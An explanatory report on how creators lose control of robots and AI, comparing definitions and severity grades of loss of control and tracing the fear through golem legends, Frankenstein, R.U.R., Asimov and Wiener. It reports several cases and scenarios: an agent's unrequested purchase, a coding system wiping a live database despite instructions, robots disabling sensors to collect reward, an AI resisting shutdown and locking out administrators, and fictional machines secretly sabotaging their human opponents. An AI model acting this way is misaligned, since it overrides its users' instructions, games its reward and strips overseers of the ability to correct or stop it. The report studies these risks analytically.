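# Out-of-control robots: how creators can lose control of the machines they build

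## What does it mean to control a machine, and to lose control of it?

A machine is out of control when the people responsible for it can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. The phrase covers events as different as an industrial arm that keeps swinging after a worker has pressed the stop button, a drone that flies on after its radio link has failed and, in more speculative writing, an AI system that prevents its developers from switching it off. Engineers, philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers all work on the problem but do not share a definition of it, and what one group calls a loss of control another may call an ordinary malfunction.

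In this report, a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts physically on the world. General-purpose AI means models or systems, such as those behind chatbots, that can do many kinds of task. It has no body unless someone connects it to one, but it raises many of the same questions, and much of the recent writing on loss of control is about it.

### A robot, a supervisor and a stop button

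A wheeled robot carries shelves of goods across a warehouse to the people who pack them. Its cameras and laser scanner detect what is ahead, its software compares this with a map and picks a path, and its motors turn the wheels. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, which repeats many times a second, a control loop. A supervisor at a nearby desk gives the robot its orders and has a red button that cuts the power to its motors. She runs a slower control loop. She looks at a screen, judges whether the robot is doing what the warehouse needs, and steps in if it is not. The two loops can fail separately. If her screen freezes, the robot may keep working perfectly, but she can no longer notice when it should stop.

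The robot's autonomy is how much it does without its supervisor. Müller (2012), in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, treats autonomy as a relation between two agents, where one is autonomous from the other to the degree that it pursues its goals without the other's input. The warehouse robot can be highly autonomous from its supervisor in choosing a route and not at all autonomous in choosing which shelf to fetch. Müller argues that machines need this independence wherever nobody can fully anticipate their surroundings. Classical industrial robots perform complicated tasks in simple, tightly arranged places, but a machine that leaves such a place will encounter things its programmers didn't anticipate. On his definition, more autonomy necessarily means less control. Müller accepts this loss, but he thinks people would find such machines easier to interact with because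 they already know how to deal with agents that have goals.

The trade-off between autonomy and control is probably less strict than it sounds, because a supervisor can keep the ability to give input without using it. If she leaves the robot alone all day but could redirect or halt it at any moment, she has given it a great deal of autonomy and kept most of her control.

### Setting goals and getting them

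Control engineering textbooks describe control as adjusting a system's input to make some output behave as desired. This works well for a motor, but Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, find it too narrow for their purpose, because a teacher can be in control of a class, or a party in control of a government, without any such physical input. They define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen whatever anyone does, and someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't control whether it wins, since a win would be luck.

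The definition separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to pursue that goal. In the warehouse, the entity might be the supervisor or the company that employs her, and the system includes the robot, its software and the staff. Chin and colleagues define a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably bring it about. "Reliably" here means with a high chance of success, not a guarantee. An entity is in control of a goal if it has a system available for which the function returns "yes". Control over one goal need not bring control over another. With a working button, for example, the supervisor is in control of the goal "the robot stands still", but she may have no control over the goal "the robot delivers two hundred shelves by noon".

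Chin and colleagues then list four things an entity needs in order to be in control, and the warehouse can fail on each.

Control requires goals that someone can set and change. An entity can lose the ability to set goals altogether, as when the supervisor faints, or lose it in one area only. More often, perhaps, it cannot revise a goal that has stopped making sense, and pursuing that goal anyway can defeat a larger one. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport, refuses to change route, and so misses the flight and then the holiday. Similarly, if a spill closes an aisle and the warehouse software cannot cancel an order already sent, the robot keeps trying to enter the aisle, the packers wait, and the parcels miss the evening truck.

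A working control loop requires sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing fails if dust covers the robot's scanner or its map is a week old. Deciding fails if the software mistakes a fallen box for a shadow, or faces so many options that it picks none. Intervening fails if the brakes have worn out or the stop signal reaches the motors two seconds late. Chin and colleagues add that good decisions depend on a good model of the surroundings, a point they take from a 1970 theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. As a real case of failed sensing, they cite Air France Flight 447, on which ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew eventually lost control.

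A control loop can also fail when no part is broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a safety engineering method that models a whole operation, including its people, as a structure of controllers and controlled processes. In this model, an operation is safe as long as the structure keeps it within set limits, and it can go outside those limits even when every component works as its designers intended. For example, two warehouse robots could block a fire exit because each is waiting for the other to pass through a narrow passage.

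Control requires enough capacity to meet disturbances. Ashby's 1956 "law of requisite variety" holds that a system must have enough different responses to counter whatever happens in its environment. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would fail however powerful the boiler was. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A robot's brakes may be strong enough for a heavy load on a wet floor, yet its software may never apply them fully because someone set a limit to keep goods from sliding off. A supervisor's capacity is also limited. She can stop one robot in a second, but if forty go wrong together, she may not have time to reach them all.

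Most systems contain subsystems with their own goals, which have to fit the goals of the whole system. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery driver who steals the truck and its contents, taking control from the company. A company can also lose control without a theft. If it pays a bonus for parcels delivered but measures delivery by barcodes scanned at the address, it may get scans instead of deliveries. In the warehouse, software that rewards robots for shelves moved per hour could push them to take short cuts through the lane reserved for people. AI researchers use the term "misalignment" for a system's tendency to pursue aims that its developers or users did not intend. They often treat it as the main route to loss of control, but in this framework it is one of four.

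The last two requirements are in tension. Strict rules keep the robot doing what the company wants, but they also leave it stuck at the first obstacle the rules don't cover. Chin and colleagues also point out that one event can fit several of their headings. The *Challenger* space shuttle broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. The seal's failure looks like a lack of capacity, but NASA was also under pressure to launch often, which conflicted with launching safely. The four requirements are therefore more useful for finding the causes of accidents than for sorting accidents into categories.

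The framework is so broad that it implies people and organisations were losing control of things long before anyone built an AI system, as Chin and colleagues say. That breadth does no harm for an engineer who wants to know why a robot went wrong, but a government that must decide which events call for an emergency response needs a narrower one.

### More control and less control

Control also comes in degrees. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, a philosophical paper on humanoid robots and AI, lists five respects in which a person can have more or less of it:

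- whether the thing follows the person's values, wishes or instructions;
- how well the person understands it;
- whether the person can monitor it;
- whether, how precisely and how easily the person can intervene;
- whether the person can change it, update it or stop it.

Someone who had all five fully, in every circumstance, would have as much control as possible. In practice, they are usually divided among different people. The warehouse supervisor can watch the robot and stop it. A programmer at the manufacturer understands the software and can update it, but is not in the building. The company's managers decide what the robot is for and may never have seen one move. After an accident, each could truthfully say that someone else had an essential part of the control.

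A stop button provides little of what is on this list. It lets the supervisor end what the robot is doing, but not steer it, see what it is about to do or understand why. The list also separates control from prediction. A supervisor who cannot tell which aisle the robot will take next lacks some understanding of it, but may still be able to halt it at will.

Nyholm adds two distinctions. Control can be direct, as when a driver turns a steering wheel, or indirect, as when a passenger tells a chauffeur where to go. It can also be more or less robust, depending on the range of circumstances in which it lasts. A skilled driver's control of a car is more robust than a novice's because it lasts in bad weather. A stop button that works over the warehouse's wireless network fails when the network does, but this weakness is easy to miss because on an ordinary day the button works as well as a more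 robust one.

Nyholm's dimensions of control include how well a person understands the controlled thing itself. Chin and colleagues leave this mostly implicit, though they do require a good model of the surroundings in which a system acts. Nyholm notes that some AI systems are "black boxes" because nobody can fully make out the patterns in their artificial neural networks. Fully understanding a machine that runs on such a network may be impossible, so control over it has to depend more on the other four dimensions.

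### What counts as losing control

Older industries already use the phrase "loss of control" in several senses. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed how some of these industries use it. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can no longer command an unmanned one. For carmakers, it can mean a rotation that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. A pilot or driver may recover from several of these events within seconds.

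The definitions in recent AI policy set the bar elsewhere, and three of them have had particular attention.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes a system that its operator can no longer control but that its manufacturer or the police could still shut down. It also excludes failures that people can put right without great expense. The report explicitly distinguishes these scenarios from the unintended behaviour AI systems show today. The first edition, in 2025, referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues observed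 that this left open whether a case where recovery was possible but very expensive would count. Under the 2026 wording, it does. Gruetzemacher (2026) has since adopted that wording for a framework on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, describes the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Losing any one of these abilities is enough, and the loss need not be harmful or permanent. Read literally, this would cover many past incidents, such as one in which a coding system wiped a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this. The Code lists loss of control as a "systemic" risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able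 to spread at scale. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which companies may follow voluntarily to meet their legal duties, also covers a narrow range of machines. It concerns providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, not the systems that other firms build with them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, which would not normally include a maker of warehouse robots.

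*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition concerns the failure of oversight, regardless of the AI's aims, so a plain malfunction can qualify. But it also requires consequences, so a system that escaped all supervision and then did nothing of note would seem to fall outside it, though "potentially catastrophic" leaves room for argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes another test, whether the human operator can still "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes, which means that an operator who can still undo the results has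 not lost control.

Suppose the warehouse robot runs on a general-purpose model and does not respond to the stop button for ten minutes, until a worker pulls out its battery. Nobody is hurt. A safety engineer would call this a loss of control and would want the fleet taken out of service. The EU Code's wording, taken alone, also covers the incident, since the supervisor could not shut the machine down, but the condition about market-wide impact excludes it. Whether it meets RAND's definition depends on how one reads "potentially". For Bengio and colleagues it plainly does not count, because the worker regained control. These verdicts are compatible, since the definitions serve different purposes, but a headline that says "AI out of control" rarely makes clear which definition is meant.

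Chin and colleagues object to all of these definitions for another reason. They argue that most of them concern control over the AI system, while people ultimately care about control over other things, such as a reliable supply of food. People may keep control of those things after losing control of an AI system, and they can also lose it while every AI system remains obedient.

### Three grades of severity

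Stix and colleagues tried to clarify what loss of control means by examining the scenarios that writers describe in detail. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that could fall under at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They sorted those 12 into three grades based on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way).

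*Deviation* covers events that cause limited harm or inconvenience and that people can contain easily. Examples are the wiped database and a case in which Operator, OpenAI's AI agent, bought something for a user who had only told it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. *Bounded* loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports can barely operate, and people take the systems offline one by one while the AI resists. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and total, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

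Stix and colleagues set the threshold between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold in a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. All 12 scenarios are well above the threshold, with the least damaging at about $30 billion. In late 2025, Stix and colleagues knew of no real event that had reached the threshold.

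The grades help distinguish a nuisance from a catastrophe, but the method behind them is rough. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an event that is terrible but brief, or one that is mild but impossible to end. Many robot accidents are terrible but brief. If a warehouse robot crushed a worker while the supervisor pressed a stop button that didn't work, the accident would cost far less than $1.4 billion and so would be graded a deviation. The need for a dollar estimate also affected which scenarios were included. Stix and colleagues concede that extinction is easy to cost, but they left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its cost was too uncertain to estimate.

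### Active and passive loss

Gradual disempowerment matters because it involves a different mechanism. Barrett and colleagues describe a distinction from the first *International AI Safety Report* between active loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The loss would be active if the warehouse robot's software learned to block the signal from the stop button. It would be passive if the button still worked but the supervisor no longer knew when to press it, because she had approved the software's suggestions every day for two years and had forgotten how to plan a shift herself.

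Bengio and colleagues confine their discussion of loss of control to the active kind and treat over-reliance separately, as a risk to human autonomy. They cite measurements of over-reliance. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support arrived. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings show skills and habits of checking getting weaker, and a supervisor needs both for her authority to have any effect, but they don't yet show anyone losing control. Bengio and colleagues describe research on how AI use affects critical thinking as nascent.

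Losses of control also differ in speed. Barrett and colleagues contrast a decisive loss, which is open and quick, with an accumulative one, in which small weaknesses build up until something triggers the loss. Passive loss will usually be slow, but a system could also undermine oversight slowly. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be hard to identify the moment it happens, especially in advance.

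The definitions differ in how well they cover passive loss of control. RAND's wording fits it quite well, since oversight can fail through neglect. The EU wording fits only once people can no longer direct a model, and someone who has merely stopped bothering to direct it still can for a while. Chin and colleagues go furthest, arguing that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, the court can no longer reliably reach its goals, even though no AI system has taken it over.

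### Who lost control, and of what?

Chin and colleagues conclude that whether control was lost always depends on whose control and which goal is meant. Their example is the *Titanic*. The captain lost control of the ship and of his life. Some passengers lost control of their luggage and arrival date but kept control of their higher goals of staying alive and reaching America. The shipping company failed to achieve its goal of carrying people safely to New York.

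Asking who lost control, and of what, also separates the loss from its consequences. A driver who skids on a wet road loses control of the truck but may regain it a second later and still arrive on time, and a thermostat can break without anyone freezing. However, Barrett and colleagues report a view that losing control over an AI system is itself a psychological harm to the people concerned, whatever follows. Anyone who holds this view still has to say which people are harmed.

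When OpenAI's agent made the purchase, the user, who had asked for a price, lost control of how to spend some money in that one transaction. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for consent before any irreversible step, so it lost control of whether the agent followed a rule it believed it had built in. Nothing in the case suggests that either the user or OpenAI had lost the power to switch the agent off.

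## Where does the idea of machines escaping their makers come from?

Storytellers described artificial beings that escape their makers' control centuries before anyone could build one. The best-known stories differ in how the escape happens. In some, the servant does exactly what its master ordered. In others, it has wishes of its own, or its maker abandons it. Mathematicians and philosophers later argued that real machines could also escape control, and one of them, Norbert Wiener, started from the stories in which the servant obeys.

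### Obedient servants

The golem of Jewish legend is a man of clay that a rabbi brings to life with combinations of Hebrew letters. Schäfer (2016), in *The Golem in Berlin*, traces the idea to the Talmud, where a rabbi makes a man who cannot speak and a colleague turns him back into dust. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish pietists in the Rhineland had a recipe for both making and unmaking a golem. They recited long tables of letters over a clay figure to raise it, then recited them in reverse to return it to the earth. Their golem did no work.

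The golem starts to cause trouble in later legends, when people want it to be useful. It is strong, it has no will of its own, and only the rabbi who made it can end its life. In the most famous version, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, who died in 1609, makes a golem to protect the city's Jews and puts it to rest before each Sabbath, but one Friday he forgets. In the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, the golem then grows and rampages until the rabbi runs out of the synagogue and tears the name of God from its mouth.

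Historians generally regard the Prague story as the invention of nineteenth-century writers, but a letter of 1674 already reports a similar legend about Rabbi Elijah of Chełm, in Poland. His golem has the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead, and rubbing out the first letter stops it by leaving the word for "dead". The golem keeps growing, and the rabbi waits until he can no longer reach its forehead. He orders it to take off its boots and rubs out the letter when it bends down. This stops the golem, but by now it is so large that the falling clay kills him.

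Schäfer treats Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" as a descendant of a tale in which the rabbi's wife sets the golem to housework. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but does not know the spell that stops it. When he splits it with a hatchet, both halves keep fetching water. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the apprentice can set the broom's goal but cannot revise it.

### Creatures with wishes of their own

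In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein works for nearly two years to bring a body to life, then runs out of the room when it opens its eyes. That night the creature comes to his bedside and stretches out a hand, and Victor flees again. He has no plan for directing the creature, and when he finds his rooms empty the next day, he claps his hands for joy, though he does not know where it has gone. An essay on the fear of technology from Aberystwyth University calls this a flight from responsibility. In the novel, the creature turns violent only after Victor and the other people it meets have rejected it, whereas the popular films encourage audiences to see it as evil from the start.

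Victor tries once to regain control. The creature learns to speak, finds him and persuades him to make it a female companion. He then fears that the pair would breed a "race of devils", as ANU Reporter, the Australian National University's magazine, recounts. He destroys the unfinished companion, and the creature takes revenge by killing his best friend and his bride. Victor's fear may have been reasonable, but by then he could influence the creature only through force and broken promises.

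The word "robot" comes from Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920. Its robots are living workers that a factory makes from artificial organic matter, and they eventually revolt and kill almost everyone. People have plenty of warning. By the second act, children have stopped being born and universities are petitioning the company to restrict production. The shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers keep ordering them. One of the factory's scientists says that people would stone anyone who demanded a halt, because robots are so convenient.

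The managers have prepared for a revolt. They think the robots cannot reproduce without the inventor's manuscript, so they plan to sail away with it and dictate terms. But the general manager's wife has just burned the manuscript, and the robots have taken the ship. Shortly before he learns this, the general manager, believing the revolt has failed, announces a hundred new factories. They will make robots of different colours and languages, so that the robots will hate one another and never unite. Once the house is surrounded, one of the men blames only the robots, while another, Alquist, blames everyone in the room, including himself. Čapek's own view seems to have been closer to Alquist's. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes him as writing that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". In his play, people lose control over many years, when they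 could have slowed production but had reasons not to.

### Asimov and the Frankenstein complex

*R.U.R.* became the model for a long run of stories and films in which inventors lose control of their robots, according to Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, an extract from a book by the literary scholar Roslynn Haynes. Isaac Asimov, one of the best-known science fiction writers, grew tired of the plot. He called the attitude behind it the "Frankenstein complex", an unreasoning fear of robots and, by extension, of computers.

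The roboticist Robin Murphy, in Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), traces the term "Frankenstein complex" to Asimov's response to a 1939 story by Eando Binder. Binder's gentle robot, Adam Link, understands why people are hostile only after finding a copy of *Frankenstein*. Murphy distinguishes the complex from the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost human. Someone with a Frankenstein complex expects intelligent robots to rise up regardless of how they look.

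Asimov had two reasons for rejecting the fear. He admitted that knowledge is dangerous, but he thought people should use it to guard against the dangers it brings, since the alternative was to give up what makes them human. He also thought of robots as artefacts, and designers build safety into artefacts, as they do with hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and valves on pressure cookers. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes Asimov describing his robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

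Their equivalent of a hilt is a set of three laws built into their brains, which Asimov first stated in the story "Runaround" in 1942:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the first or second law.

Most of the stories are about these laws going wrong. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury gets a casually worded order to fetch something from a dangerous place. It runs in circles because the order pulls it forward and its unusually strong self-protection pushes it back. Clarke describes other cases, including a robot that is told to "pull the bar towards you firmly" and bends the bar, because it is far stronger than the person giving the order. A mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because the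 truth would hurt them. Robots also have to decide who counts as human, so whoever defines "human" for them can decide whom the laws protect.

These robots fail because they have to interpret words such as "firmly", "harm" and "human", not because they rebel. A knife's hilt works without any interpretation, so Asimov's comparison is weaker than it first appears.

The order of the laws also creates a problem. Clarke notes that the second law seems to require a robot to let people dismantle it, but that in some of the stories it may refuse if its destruction would harm someone. Under the laws, a robot therefore has a reason to refuse if it believes people would suffer without it. Asimov used similar reasoning in "The Evitable Conflict", where computers called the Machines run the world economy and begin to make small errors. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are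 deliberate and weaken a movement that opposes the Machines, which have concluded that humanity is safest with them in charge. According to Deseret News (2026), the story ends with Calvin calling this wonderful and the head of the world government calling it horrible, and Asimov does not decide between them.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), mechanical "humanoids" exist to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They forbid cooking because kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces, driving because drivers have accidents, and novels because characters in them are unhappy. They operate on the brains of people who object. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, points out how close their rule is to Asimov's laws and reads both writers' machines as pictures of the state, with Asimov sympathetic to a planned economy and Williamson defending individual freedom. Politics may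 explain why Asimov found the prospect of such machines attractive and Williamson did not, but the rule is a problem under either politics. Both writers rank protection above obedience and make no exception for a risk that someone has chosen to take, so a robot that applied Asimov's first law strictly would also have to stop people from driving.

### Dependence and superior intelligence

The English writer Samuel Butler turned the fear into a half-joking argument in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He proposed that machines were evolving as living things do, only much faster, and that people were becoming their attendants. He expanded the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which philosophers persuade a nation to destroy its machines. One passage, quoted in an Aberystwyth University essay on machines in fiction, lists the miners, merchants and sailors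 who keep engines supplied with coal, and suggests that more people may now tend machines than tend other people.

A miner who digs coal for an engine is working for its owner, since the engine has no wants, so counting such workers proves less than it seems to. Butler's better point is that a country that depends on machines to feed itself can't switch them off without starving, even if every switch works.

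Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited *Erewhon* in a lecture in 1951. He argued that machines able to think and learn would soon outstrip human powers, partly because they would not die and could sharpen one another's wits. People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, he said. In a radio talk the same year, he allowed that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments. Turing did not explain how machines that outthink people would come to control them. Outthinking people is not enough by itself, since a chess program can beat every human player without controlling anything outside the game.

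In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines might far surpass people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Even if such a machine designs better than any person, an explosion is not guaranteed, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, or might have to wait for factories and experiments. His proviso also means that people would depend on the machine itself for advice on controlling it.

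### Wiener's argument from speed and literal obedience

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published a more careful argument in the journal *Science* in 1960. It has three premises:

1. A machine pursues the purpose that people put into it, which may differ from the purpose they have in mind.
2. People often cannot state what they want fully enough to exclude results they would hate.
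3. The machine acts so quickly, or so irrevocably, that nobody can find out what it is doing and step in before it has finished.

If all three hold, people have to get the purpose right before they start the machine, and they may well fail. The argument applies even if the machine isn't conscious, hostile or ambitious.

Wiener illustrated the idea with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. He also had to explain how a machine could defeat the designer who gave it all its powers. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, the blogger aelkus sets out the answer from Wiener's later book *God and Golem, Inc.* A program can learn to beat the person who wrote it at a game if the legal moves are knowable, some measure ranks them as better or worse, and the program can adjust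 its play to score higher. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, also pointed to learning in 1965, when an Israeli institute named its new computer Golem Aleph at his suggestion. According to the National Library of Israel, he doubted that the golem of Prague could have corrected its mistakes but thought the new one seemed able to learn.

Experience supports the first premise. aelkus mentions simulated creatures that "learn to walk" by exploiting faults in the simulator's physics, and robots that earn their reward for finishing a job by disabling the sensors that would detect more work. But general-purpose AI can often infer what a vague request means, though it can also infer wrongly, as OpenAI's agent did when it made its unrequested purchase.

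Whether the second premise holds depends on the task. A lift can go wrong in so few ways that its designers can list nearly all of them, but nobody could do this for a machine instructed to run a hospital.

The third premise is the weakest. According to ANU Reporter, trading algorithms in the 2010 "Flash Crash" wiped a trillion dollars off the US stock market in 36 minutes before human traders regained control. The algorithms were too fast for their supervisors, but the damage was largely reversible, and prices in a key futures market steadied after a five-second automatic pause. When people are too slow to intervene, designers can therefore add an automatic brake or slow the machine down. But they may not, since a trader or an army that slows its machines may lose to one that doesn't. Later researchers also argue that a machine might resist interruption, because it can't finish its task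 if someone switches it off.

aelkus makes a different criticism, which is that Wiener tells the story from the designer's point of view. The post describes a teenager whose old laptop is secretly recording her because she can neither afford nor understand the software that would protect it. The laptop is out of her control, although it does just what the intruder wants.

### Technology that nobody steers

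In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described how people can lose control of technology without an intruder or a clever machine being involved. They adopt a technology to improve their lives, come to depend on it, and then reorganise their lives to keep it going. aelkus gives a small example in which users work around a program's bugs for so long that they forget the bugs were mistakes. A larger example, also from aelkus, comes from the military. Armed forces buy computer networks to become more flexible. Generals then use the video links to command corporals, the networks become targets, and analysts advise handing more decisions to machines because the enemy's machines are so fast. People are doing all this themselves, though an outsider might suspect that a hidden AI was directing it for its own benefit.

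This comes close to what Barrett and colleagues call passive loss of control. It is hard to test, since almost any technology that people keep using could count as one they cannot give up. Asimov, who did not share Winner's pessimism, supplied some evidence for it. He remarked in 1981, as quoted in an essay on control from Aberystwyth University, that the atomic bomb had made people more willing to oppose dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons and breeder reactors, but that they had not yet given up a single one. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later phased most of them out, so dependence can be reversed, at least when substitutes exist.

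### How many people fear robots?

Asimov assumed that people fear robots. Robohub's article says this is endlessly debated, and large surveys give his assumption little support. In the European Union's 2012 Eurobarometer survey of 26,751 people in 27 countries, 70% had a positive view of robots. The 2017 survey of 27,901 people covered robots and artificial intelligence together, and 61% were positive, although 88% agreed that these technologies need careful management. Because the wording changed, the two results don't reliably show a fall in positive views. Asimov also wanted careful management, so wanting it isn't a sign of a Frankenstein complex.

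Psychologists and roboticists have also tried to measure the Frankenstein complex. Dag Syrdal, Tatsuya Nomura and Kerstin Dautenhahn used the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire in a cross-cultural survey in 2013. It covers anxiety about humanoid robots and worry about their social risks, but also trust in their developers and hopes for their use in daily life. Murphy takes the questionnaire's existence as a sign that these researchers believe the complex is real. A high score is weak evidence for the complex, because someone can worry that humanoids will take people's jobs without expecting them to revolt.

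Attitudes to robots seem to differ between countries, but the studies described here do not show a general divide between Japan and the West. Frédéric Kaplan's 2004 paper *Who is afraid of the humanoid?*, which Murphy calls the baseline on cultural differences, helped to turn the popular claim that Japanese people welcome robots while Westerners fear them into a research question. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested the claim by asking 467 people from seven countries 14 questions about negative attitudes to robots. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities devoted to Sony's robot dog, Aibo, so the results do not represent whole nations. A 2015 study by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn did find the British more negative about humanoid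 robots than the Japanese.

### Does fiction mislead?

Many critics complain that fiction gives machines human motives. Their usual example is HAL 9000, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on the crew of its spaceship. The philosopher Edward Ballard, quoted in Aberystwyth University's essay, argued in 1978 that a computer remains a mechanism however complex or cleverly programmed it is, and so could not come to hate its operator. Deseret News instead explains HAL's behavior by its conflicting orders. HAL has to give the crew accurate information but also conceal the true nature of the mission, and when the two orders conflict, it puts the mission first. If this explanation is right, the crew die because of badly combined instructions, and a computer can be dangerous even if it cannot hate.

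The complaint that these stories give machines human motives is fair to *R.U.R.* and the *Terminator* films, whose machines fight for their own survival or freedom. It does not apply to the golem that the rabbi forgot, the apprentice's broom or Williamson's humanoids, and Wiener's argument does not assume that machines have human motives.

Fiction can also mislead because a plot needs something to go wrong, so the number of stories about runaway machines is not evidence of how often machines run away. aelkus adds that horror stories need an enemy that nobody can understand or contain. Anyone who assumes the same of a real machine has ruled out every defence before looking for one.

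Stories also affect where people look for danger. ANU Reporter argues that the real Frankenstein's monster will almost certainly not look human, citing the Australian government's "robo-debt" scheme. From 2017, its automated data-matching led officials to pursue tens of thousands of people for money they did not owe. The software caused this harm without any intent to harm, and the officials who could have stopped it trusted its results.

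## Is an unpredictable machine out of control?

The robo-debt software followed fixed rules, so anyone who knew them could have predicted whom it would pursue. Much of the alarm about newer machines starts from the complaint that nobody can predict what they will do next. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Robot behaviour is creeping beyond our control*, relayed two examples from a Financial Times article. AlphaGo's creators admitted that they could not have foreseen the winning moves their program made in the board game Go. Facebook, according to the article, shut down a pair of chatbots after they developed their own language.

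Some machines that are under control are predictable and others are not, and the same is true of machines that are out of control. The headline, however, treats surprise as a step towards losing control.

| | People can direct, correct or stop it | People cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A lift that goes to the floor someone has chosen | A loaded truck whose brakes have failed on a long, straight hill |
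| Unpredictable | AlphaGo in its 2016 match against a champion | The trading algorithms of the 2010 Flash Crash, until traders regained control |

The truck's driver can work out roughly where it will be in ten seconds and how fast it will be going. That may help him warn people at the bottom of the hill, but it doesn't help him slow the truck. The trading algorithms surprised their owners and also acted faster than they could respond. Accidents like this are memorable, which may be why people tend to confuse being unpredictable with being out of control.

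Predictability and control both come in degrees, and both depend on what someone is trying to predict or control. A person waiting for either of two lifts may not know which will arrive first, but she can be fairly sure that one will come soon.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a program with two neural networks, one that selects moves and one that predicts who will win from a given position. The company first trained the program on thousands of games between experts. It then had the program play different versions of itself thousands of times and strengthened whatever led to wins, a method called reinforcement learning. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

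At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played in an empty part of the board, on the fifth line from the edge. IT Brew (2025) reports that the move seemed like a mistake to the announcers and to many of the Go players in the room. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond*, the company's account of the match ten years on, that about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

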